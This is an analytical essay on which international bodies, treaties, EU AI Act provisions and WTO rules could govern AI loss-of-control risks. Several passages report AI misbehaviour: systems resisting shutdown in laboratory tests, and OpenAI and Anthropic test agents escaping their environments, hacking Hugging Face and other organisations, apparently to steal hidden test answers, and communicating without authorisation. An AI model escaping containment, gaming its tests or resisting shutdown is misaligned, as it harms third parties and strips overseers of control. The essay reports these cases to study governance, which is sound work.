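Governments wrote treaties on pathogens, nerve agents and computer crime long before AI models could help with any of them, but none of these older treaties deals with software that acts outside its operators' control. The closest older talks, on autonomous weapons, take place under a 1980 treaty on conventional arms and concern human control over the use of force, not how a company contains its model. Any authority over loss of control would therefore have to come from the bodies and agreements that governments have made for AI itself, nearly all of them since 2019.

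When a body's authority begins matters even more for loss of control than for the other hazards. Control can be lost during testing, so authority that begins at release would come too late.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings and compare policies.

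This subject is broad enough to include loss of control. The panel's preliminary report, which came out days before the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, covers laboratory tests of systems that resisted shutdown. The panel did not first have to connect those tests to a weapon or a disease, as it would have had to at the bodies for biological or chemical hazards.

The resolution limits both bodies to the non-military domain. This limit fits general-purpose models poorly, because a developer can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. The panel could presumably report on how such a model behaves in civilian tests, but not on how an army lost control of it.

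The panel only has the power to study existing research, so it has no right to a developer's weights, test results or incident logs. This limits its work on loss of control more than on most subjects, because the companies hold much of the best evidence, including evidence on the agents that escaped in 2026.

Every UN member can take part, but the United States objected to the panel from the start. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The objection is legally weak, because the International Court of Justice's 1962 presumption in favour of UN actions would cover a panel that only writes reports and imposes no obligations. But the panel needs information from American companies, and their government's hostility may make them less willing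 to provide it.

The Dialogue cannot make rules to fill the gap. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, told a UN summit held alongside the Dialogue that getting 193 states to agree was "almost impossible". Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE thought governments would struggle to conclude a treaty before the next Dialogue in 2027. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) calls the UN "institutionally incapable" of passing binding resolutions that would redistribute control over AI development. This is true of the panel, the Dialogue and the Assembly, but the Security Council has the legal power to bind states, although a veto can block its resolutions.

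The panel may write about a model at any stage, including before its release. But its yearly cycle is slow when companies release new models every few months. According to Stokel-Walker, the panel warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate organisation for AI in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on July 30 and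 31, according to a China Central Television report (2026, in Chinese). By November 9, the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Yicai (2026, in Chinese) reported, and the United States is not among them.

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public in English, Chinese or Russian. The Chinese legislature's ratification decision is a single sentence that does not reproduce the text. The most detailed public account, by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article.

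By his account, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes, and one of them is to address AI's risks collectively while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Loss of control fits within that phrase. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- matching members that need AI with members that can supply it;
- helping members build skills and capacity;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice;
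- encouraging scientific cooperation and an open-source ecosystem;
- promoting global governance of AI in step with the UN;
- working with other international organisations.

None of these functions involves licensing, inspecting or prohibiting a model. The organisation also encourages members to share models as open source, which makes it an unlikely place to seek an order against publishing one.

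Magliveras nevertheless thinks that WAICO might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. The agreement does create a Council, which decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. But a voting rule doesn't determine what a body has the power to decide, as the World Health Organization's supporters learned in 1996. Unless an unpublished article obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions on AI safety, the words "align" and "promote" give the Council no power to bind them. Xinhua's report on WAICO's priorities (2026, in Chinese) supports this narrower reading. It describes the organisation as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says membership will not put unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

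WAICO's funding rules would also be a concern if members ever wanted it to supervise developers, because the Council may accept contributions from companies and individuals, provided that these do not distort the organisation's purposes. Members can leave with a year's notice.

The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026), and the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement on November 18, Vesti (2026, in Russian) reported. No third acceptance had been publicly reported by early December, so the agreement was probably not yet in force. One more would bring it into force, but the organisation would then have only three members, and Magliveras points out that two would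 make a quorum.

Even when fully operational, WAICO would have no authority over a model from an American developer. China has joined, and most of the leading open-weight models are developed there, but the Chinese government can already restrict them under its own law.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, produced the first treaty on AI intended to be legally binding. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce its full text.

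The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence covers activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not mention loss of control, but its scope does not exclude the hazard, since a system that escaped its operators and shut down a hospital would plainly threaten human rights. Two of its duties are close to what a regulator of releases would want. Article 16 requires each state to have measures to identify and prevent risks, and these must "require, where appropriate, testing" before anyone makes a system available for first use. Each state must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it judges incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

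The words "where appropriate" leave governments considerable discretion, and governments only have to assess whether a ban is needed. That duty concerns uses of AI systems, so a government could meet it by considering a ban on autonomous agents in power stations, for example, without asking whether a company should publish the underlying model.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define. A government could try to argue that voluntary commitments are enough, so the same release could face legal duties in one state and a code of conduct in another, with both states claiming to comply.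 The European Commission proposed that the EU take the stricter option by applying the main chapters to companies through the AI Act.

**National security and defence.** States need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting their national security interests, as long as they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The security exception is not limited to government agencies, so it could include a developer's work for an intelligence service. Since WAICO and the two UN bodies also exclude military AI, none of the four covers a military system that escapes human control.

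The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", which seems to exclude most of what happens inside a company before a release. This exception ends if "testing or similar activities" take place in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent can reach the open internet and break into other people's computers arguably meets that description, while a test on an isolated machine does not. Internal deployment is less certain, because it is unclear whether a model that a company's own staff use every day counts as "made available".

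Despite the research exception, Article 25 requires states to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that have arisen "in research contexts" and in the private sector. If a developer told its government about an escape during testing, the convention would give that government a reason to warn the other states, but only national law could make the developer report it.

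Each state must appoint an independent body to oversee compliance at home. Internationally, there is only a Conference of the Parties, which reads states' reports, discusses amendments and makes recommendations. It cannot inspect developers or give them orders. States settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. The EU published the text in its Official Journal in May 2026, but Magliveras, writing on August 24, found that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified. The treaty was almost certainly not in force by early December, because five signatories would have had to ratify it in the last week of August.

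The United States signed the convention in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. China did not take part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation after the convention takes effect, with the unanimous consent of its parties.

### Recommendations, company reports and safety institutes

Several older instruments describe loss of control more directly than these treaties do, but none gives anyone power over a release.

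UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It asks states to make sure that people can always be held responsible for AI systems, and it advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to machines.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024 to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is about as close as any intergovernmental text comes to requiring an off switch. But it too is a recommendation, and a developer that had published its model's weights could not follow it.

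In 2023 the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release and consider risks including models that copy themselves or train other models. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code, publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about their safety practices. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Participation is voluntary, and nobody can penalise a company for a worrying answer.

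National AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network helps the institutes agree on methods and run joint exercises. It has no treaty, so any power to demand a model or delay its release would have to come from an institute's national law.

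### How researchers have mapped the field

With so many bodies in existence, several researchers have tried to count and compare them. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen instruments and institutions in June 2026, a month before the signing in Shanghai. They picked prominent examples from four groups (Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies of the global South, and China's initiatives) and worked from public founding documents. They recorded who may join each one, and awarded a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored how strongly each document stresses various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these scores into an index:

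orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scored −2, the Council of Europe's convention −1.5, the UN panel and Dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine membership open to any state, no test of political values and a focus on development.

The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so it runs from −2 to +3, and zero is not a neutral score. A document that fully stressed all five principles would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation, which is also open to every state, scored +1. The index also combines safety with rights, so it cannot show whether a body deals with loss of control.

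The points for organisation don't measure legal power either. The OECD's principles and the Council of Europe's convention both got four out of five, although only the convention would bind anyone. WAICO got one point. The agreement signed in July has since given it voting rules and, at least on paper, a secretariat, but no evident power over developers.

A larger study, by Geith and colleagues in 2025, coded more than a hundred institutions. As Guey and colleagues summarise it, the field is concentrated in Europe, no institution ranks above the others, and many of them do similar work. Political scientists call a set of overlapping, unranked institutions a regime complex. Someone worried about a particular release therefore has no senior body to appeal to when the others decline to act. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) analysed 714 documents from the UN,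 the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and favour cooperation in specific domains over one general framework.

The most quoted count of which countries take part in international AI initiatives comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. It covers seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. The seven G7 members took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none.

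The figure of 118 is good evidence about who gets to help write the rules, and it explains much of WAICO's appeal. It is weaker evidence of a gap in authority, because none of the seven initiatives gave any body the power to halt a release. Six were principles or declarations, and the other was the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention.

### Whether bodies without power can change what developers do

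Many officials at these bodies accept that their organisations cannot give orders but still think they matter. At the Geneva summit, Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate, which leaves national frameworks and company policies that apply across borders. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, argued that following international standards gives a company credibility, market access and easier financing (Stokel-Walker reports both remarks). A developer might therefore comply with a text that no one can enforce, because its customers and investors expect it to.

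There is also evidence that wording from non-binding texts can make its way into binding law. The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD's recommendation, and the AI Act's definition, which helps determine which companies the EU can fine, is close to both. The UN panel could have a similar effect. If it described loss of control precisely enough to test for, a legislature could copy the description into a statute, and regulators might then measure the same thing even without a treaty.

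The case for soft influence is persuasive for vocabulary and test methods, which spread over years, but much less so for a release next month. Soft influence depends on someone with real power adopting the text, and it works best on companies that already want to be seen as responsible. A developer racing a competitor, or with no foreign customers to lose, has less reason to care. Voluntary bodies may also rely on the companies they hope to influence. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in July 2026 to widen access to AI and build trust in it, has executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft among its more than 40 members, and its organisers gave it no regulatory role. Civil society groups complained that they had no seat.

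In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested the safety of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The tests gave the institutes early evidence that no treaty would have given them, but the arrangement was voluntary. The institutes had access only because the developers agreed to provide it, and both companies remained free to release the models whatever the tests found.

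## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to require a company to take a model off the EU market. None of the UN, arms-control or AI bodies has a comparable power over a company. The British and American institutes could test new models in 2024 only because the developers let them.

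### Why foreign companies have to obey

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly. According to the European Commission's guidance, it covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The United States and China did not have to consent, because the Act's duties apply to companies that do business in the EU.

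A company can place a model on the market through an API, a download or a cloud service, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, includes models supplied free of charge if the supply is part of a commercial activity. The Act therefore covers a Chinese company that publishes weights for anyone to download, but perhaps not a hobbyist who does the same.

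The Act also covers a broad range of risks. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Unlike a health agency or the OPCW, the Commission does not have to connect a model to a particular disease or chemical. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

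### Which models count as systemic risks

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", those so capable or widely used that their harms could spread across the Union. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed parts of the Act in July 2026. The Commission's online edition, consolidated to July 27, marks amended passages and shows no changes to the articles on classification, information requests, evaluations, withdrawal or fines.

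Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

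Tokens are words or pieces of words, and active parameters are the weights that the model uses to process each one. Each active weight takes about two operations to process a token, and about four more to work out how training should adjust the weight. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

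This is 20% above the threshold, which the model would have crossed after about 16.7 trillion tokens. Training a model with half as many active parameters on the same data would take 6 × 10^24 operations, so the presumption would not apply, although the Commission could still designate the model. The Act counts cumulative computation, so fine-tuning before release adds to the total.

Compute is a rough guide to danger. A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A more serious problem is that the class includes only general-purpose models. The specialised models that designed working viruses in 2025 can do only a narrow range of tasks, so these rules might not cover a similar model, however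 dangerous.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A provider can often work this out from its training plan, so the duty may begin before training does. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as a systemic-risk model once it finds out. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

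### What the developer must do

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them. Open-source models are exempt from some of this paperwork unless they are systemic-risk models. A developer therefore cannot reduce its duties for a dangerous model by publishing the weights.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must:

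- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. The Act sets no level of risk above which a company must keep a model private. A dispute over a dangerous release would therefore be about whether the company had assessed the risk properly and done enough to reduce it.

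### From a question to a withdrawal

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If these fail, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply, whereas companies in competition cases may decline what the Commission calls a "simple" request for information.

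If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or bring in independent experts. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's panel on AI. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing. OPCW inspectors would have to negotiate for such access, and the UN's panel has no right to it.

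The Commission may have trouble using all this access. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Outside experts will help, but the best qualified may have worked for the developers, and the Commission has to take such ties into account.

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to stop or reverse a release. "Where necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article requires an evaluation for a request to reduce a risk but not for a withdrawal, so the Commission could argue that it may act on other evidence, such as a developer's own test results. A court would probably still expect the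 Commission to show why a milder measure would not work. The Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) also presents withdrawal as a way of enforcing the provider's duties, so a company that had met them all would have a good defence.

If a provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This could suit both sides if, for example, a developer agreed to offer a model only through an API until it had fixed a problem.

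### What refusal costs

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a request for measures, withholds information or access, or breaks the Act's other rules. Negligence is enough for a fine, whereas the cybercrime treaties require proof of intent.

The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the calculation is:

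3% × €30 billion = €900 million

A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days of the company's revenue. That limit equals the fixed limit of €15 million at a turnover of €500 million. The higher limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of a year's revenue. The Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, so an actual fine might be far smaller.

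A rich company that expected to earn more than €900 million from a model might keep selling it. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, the recurring charges that regulators use to force compliance, but does not set any. Even so, few companies that hope to keep selling in Europe would openly defy the Commission.

Fines also take time, because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the file and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

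### Notice instead of approval

The AI Act does not require approval before the release of a general-purpose model. A provider has to notify the Commission if its model is in the systemic-risk class, but it does not have to wait for a reply. A company could send its notification, complete its own risk assessment and publish the weights the next day.

The Commission's implementing regulation, which took effect on August 10, 2026, allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It may do so in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which is the closest the Act's procedure comes to a power to stop a release in advance.

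One weakness of this power is that the Commission needs a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning evidence that the provider has probably already broken the Act. A company that failed to notify the Commission would meet that condition. But if most of a provider's duties begin only when the model reaches the market, a company that has notified on time and is about to publish a dangerous model may not have infringed anything.

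The regulation's legal basis is also open to challenge. The Commission adopted it under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. Neither provision mentions interim measures, and under the EU's treaties an implementing regulation may carry out its parent law but not add to it. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers, much as WHO had in 1996. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only deals with urgent cases. That reply has some force, but a developer facing an order would have good reason to test it in court.

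### The agents that escaped in summer 2026

The first enforcement case concerns models that escaped during testing, before their release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, in a closed environment. An agent running on them exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to The Next Web, it was trying to steal the hidden answers to the test.

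OpenAI published a report on August 26 that, according to Zhang Ying (2026), writing in Chinese for Internet Law Review, described several kinds of misbehaviour in models with reduced safeguards, including unauthorised communication. Safety experts found that staff had noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI liable and worked with the company to repair the damage. However, a legal non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

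Anthropic disclosed a similar failure. One of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among more than thirty recipients. Later reports date the requests about the escapes to October. The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor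 the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. They could open in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

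### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any power over these incidents. Those who think it has none rely mainly on Article 2(8), which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. According to the preamble, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this covers testing a future product as well as pure science. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act plainly excludes development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

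The Act's definitions support this view. Zhang points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, gives the same interpretation. A company whose agent breaks into a website has not supplied it to anyone there. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

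An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't show that the Act gives the Commission that responsibility. The Act's rules for models depend on supply to the EU market, and no article applies them to a model just because it affects that market. The Commission needs a basis in the Act's text, and it has several arguments of varying strength for one.

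**Real-world testing.** The exclusion in Article 2(8), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception is a weak basis for applying the Act to an agent loose on the internet. Although the agent is in real-world conditions, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. Neither company meant to run a trial on other people's computers.

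Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" would add very little if a company could ignore everything that happened before release. Defenders of the exemption can answer that the duty starts when the model reaches the market and then also covers risks left over from its development. This reading fits the definitions better, but it would still expose a company to enforcement if it later released the same model without fixing the problem.

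The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but not when they use systemic-risk models. If OpenAI or Anthropic was already using the escaped models for its own work in the EU, the Commission could argue that the testing phase had ended. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, think the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, but they too exclude experiments and training before deployment. The Commission's argument would therefore not hold if the companies were only testing the models.

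**Models already on sale.** The exclusion applies only before a model reaches the market. Euronews reported that both incidents took place before then, but The Next Web described Sol as OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, the exclusion would not cover later tests of it. Both companies also sell other systemic-risk models there, and they must assess those models' risks and keep them secure. A weak test environment could also be evidence that a company was failing in these duties.

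The case for the exemption is stronger if the Commission wants to fine a company only for what an unreleased model did during a test. The Commission has a stronger legal basis for requesting information, because Article 91 covers any information it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and both companies are providers of other models. It would have the best chance of imposing a fine if it showed that the escapes revealed a breach affecting a model on the EU market.

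OpenAI's conduct may help the Commission a little. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to a headline linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. But the company may only have been cautious, and its compliance does not widen the law. Legislators could settle the matter by making development itself a trigger, as Illinois has done in its AI safety law, according to Zhang.

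### Withdrawing weights that people already have

A withdrawal works best against a model that people use as a service, because the developer can block users in the EU and leave the model running elsewhere. This is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which the American order to Anthropic required. Some people would get around the block, but most businesses would not risk it.

If the developer has published the weights, it can delete its own download page, shut down any hosted version in the EU and ask other sites to remove their copies. It cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded, and an anonymous user could upload the weights again within minutes. Article 93 requests are directed at the developer as the model's provider, so they would not oblige a hosting site or a user to do anything.

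A withdrawal could still reduce the number of people who use the model. Reputable cloud companies would probably stop offering it, and European businesses would be reluctant to build products on it. The effect might be greatest for the largest models, which need expensive hardware. A withdrawal would do much less to stop a small group that already had a copy and wanted to make a pathogen, because that group would not care whether the model was legally on the market.

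The Commission would also have difficulty enforcing the Act against a developer that has no staff, assets or customers in Europe. The Act requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company could ignore this too, and EU officials cannot search an office in Shenzhen or San Francisco. A developer may even be able to avoid the rules with a licence that forbids use in the EU, although Europeans could still download the weights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market anyway becomes the responsible provider.

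## Trade law and export controls

A government that keeps a foreign AI model off its market restricts trade, and the developer's home state can challenge the restriction at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States and China. The developer cannot bring a case itself. WTO treaties bind governments and not companies, so the WTO cannot prohibit a release, but its dispute panels can rule on a member's ban if another member complains.

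A dispute of this kind could easily arise. American officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs), according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", Lawfare reports. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

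### Is a model a good or a service?

Suppose a country bans a foreign model offered online because tests show it gives real help with making pathogens. The WTO has one main treaty for goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and another for services, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATT forbids import bans on any product unless an exception applies. Under GATS, a country must open its market only in the sectors it has listed in its schedule of commitments.

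A model accessed through an API is almost certainly a service. Like a client of a foreign data-processing firm, the customer sends a request and gets an answer but never receives the program itself.

Downloaded weights are harder to classify than software on a disc, which is a good. WTO members have argued since 1998 about whether software is still a good when it is downloaded. If weights were goods, a separate agreement on technical regulations could also apply, including its rule that governments should base their regulations on international standards.

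### When a ban is a quota of zero

The closest precedent for banning an online service concerns gambling. Antigua and Barbuda, which hosted many betting websites, complained that American laws stopped its companies from serving customers in the United States. The United States had listed "other recreational services" in its schedule of WTO commitments. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the WTO's Appellate Body held that this entry included gambling, although the United States denied having meant to include it.

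Article XVI of GATS forbids a country to limit the number of suppliers or the quantity of service in a sector listed in its schedule, unless the schedule reserves the right to do so. In US–Gambling, the United States argued that its laws against online gambling set no numerical limit, but the WTO Appellate Body ruled that a total ban has the same effect as a quota of zero.

By this reasoning, a country that had listed data processing without reservations would probably break Article XVI if it banned all foreign AI services. It is less clear whether banning one model would break it. Article XVI covers limits on quantity, not rules on quality, so the government could argue that it was enforcing a safety standard, as when it refuses a licence to an unqualified engineer. It could add that any company could still enter the market with a safer model. These arguments would be much weaker if the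 government banned every model from one country, which could also break its duty to treat WTO members alike.

### Public order

A country that breaks Article XVI can still win a dispute under Article XIV, which allows measures necessary to protect life, health or public morals, or to maintain public order. A footnote limits the public-order exception to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A credible risk of a pandemic would surely qualify.

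It is harder to show that a ban is necessary. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade, then considers whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. If the model runs as a service, its home state could propose stronger filters or identity checks instead. If the weights are public, there is no obvious alternative to a ban, but the home state could argue that a ban achieves little once people everywhere have copies.

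Article XIV also forbids arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade. The Appellate Body accepted that the American gambling laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order, but the United States lost on this point because another statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A government would have the same problem if it banned a foreign model while an equally dangerous domestic one stayed on sale, or if it openly banned Chinese models to punish distillation, since that ban would protect its companies more than its public.

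### Security claims

Article XIV *bis* of GATS lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances. The most relevant one for AI is a war or "other emergency in international relations". Some governments, including the United States, maintain that they alone decide whether the exception applies to their actions.

In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel rejected that view. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail shipments to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia, with American support, replied that the panel had no power to review a security claim. The panel was interpreting GATT's exception, which has nearly the same wording, and it reviewed the claim in three steps:

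1. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed, meaning something like armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
2. It let Russia define its own security interests, provided that it did so in good faith.
3. It checked that the restrictions were a plausible way to protect those interests.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in a state of emergency since 2014.

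A government that banned a dangerous model would pass the second and third steps fairly easily but would have more trouble proving an emergency. In 2022 a panel rejected the United States' argument that a worldwide glut of steel was an emergency justifying tariffs, and commercial rivalry over AI would probably not qualify either. A series of damaging attacks by another state's hackers might. If the government was mainly worried about students or criminals misusing the model, it would do better to rely on the public order exception.

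GATS also lets members take measures to meet their UN Charter obligations to maintain peace, which would include complying with a Security Council order to block a model.

### Rulings without an appeal court

Even a clear WTO ruling might change little. The WTO asks a losing member to change its measure, and if the member refuses, the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with tariffs. It cannot fine the loser or compensate the developer. Antigua asked for $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, and arbitrators allowed it $21 million.

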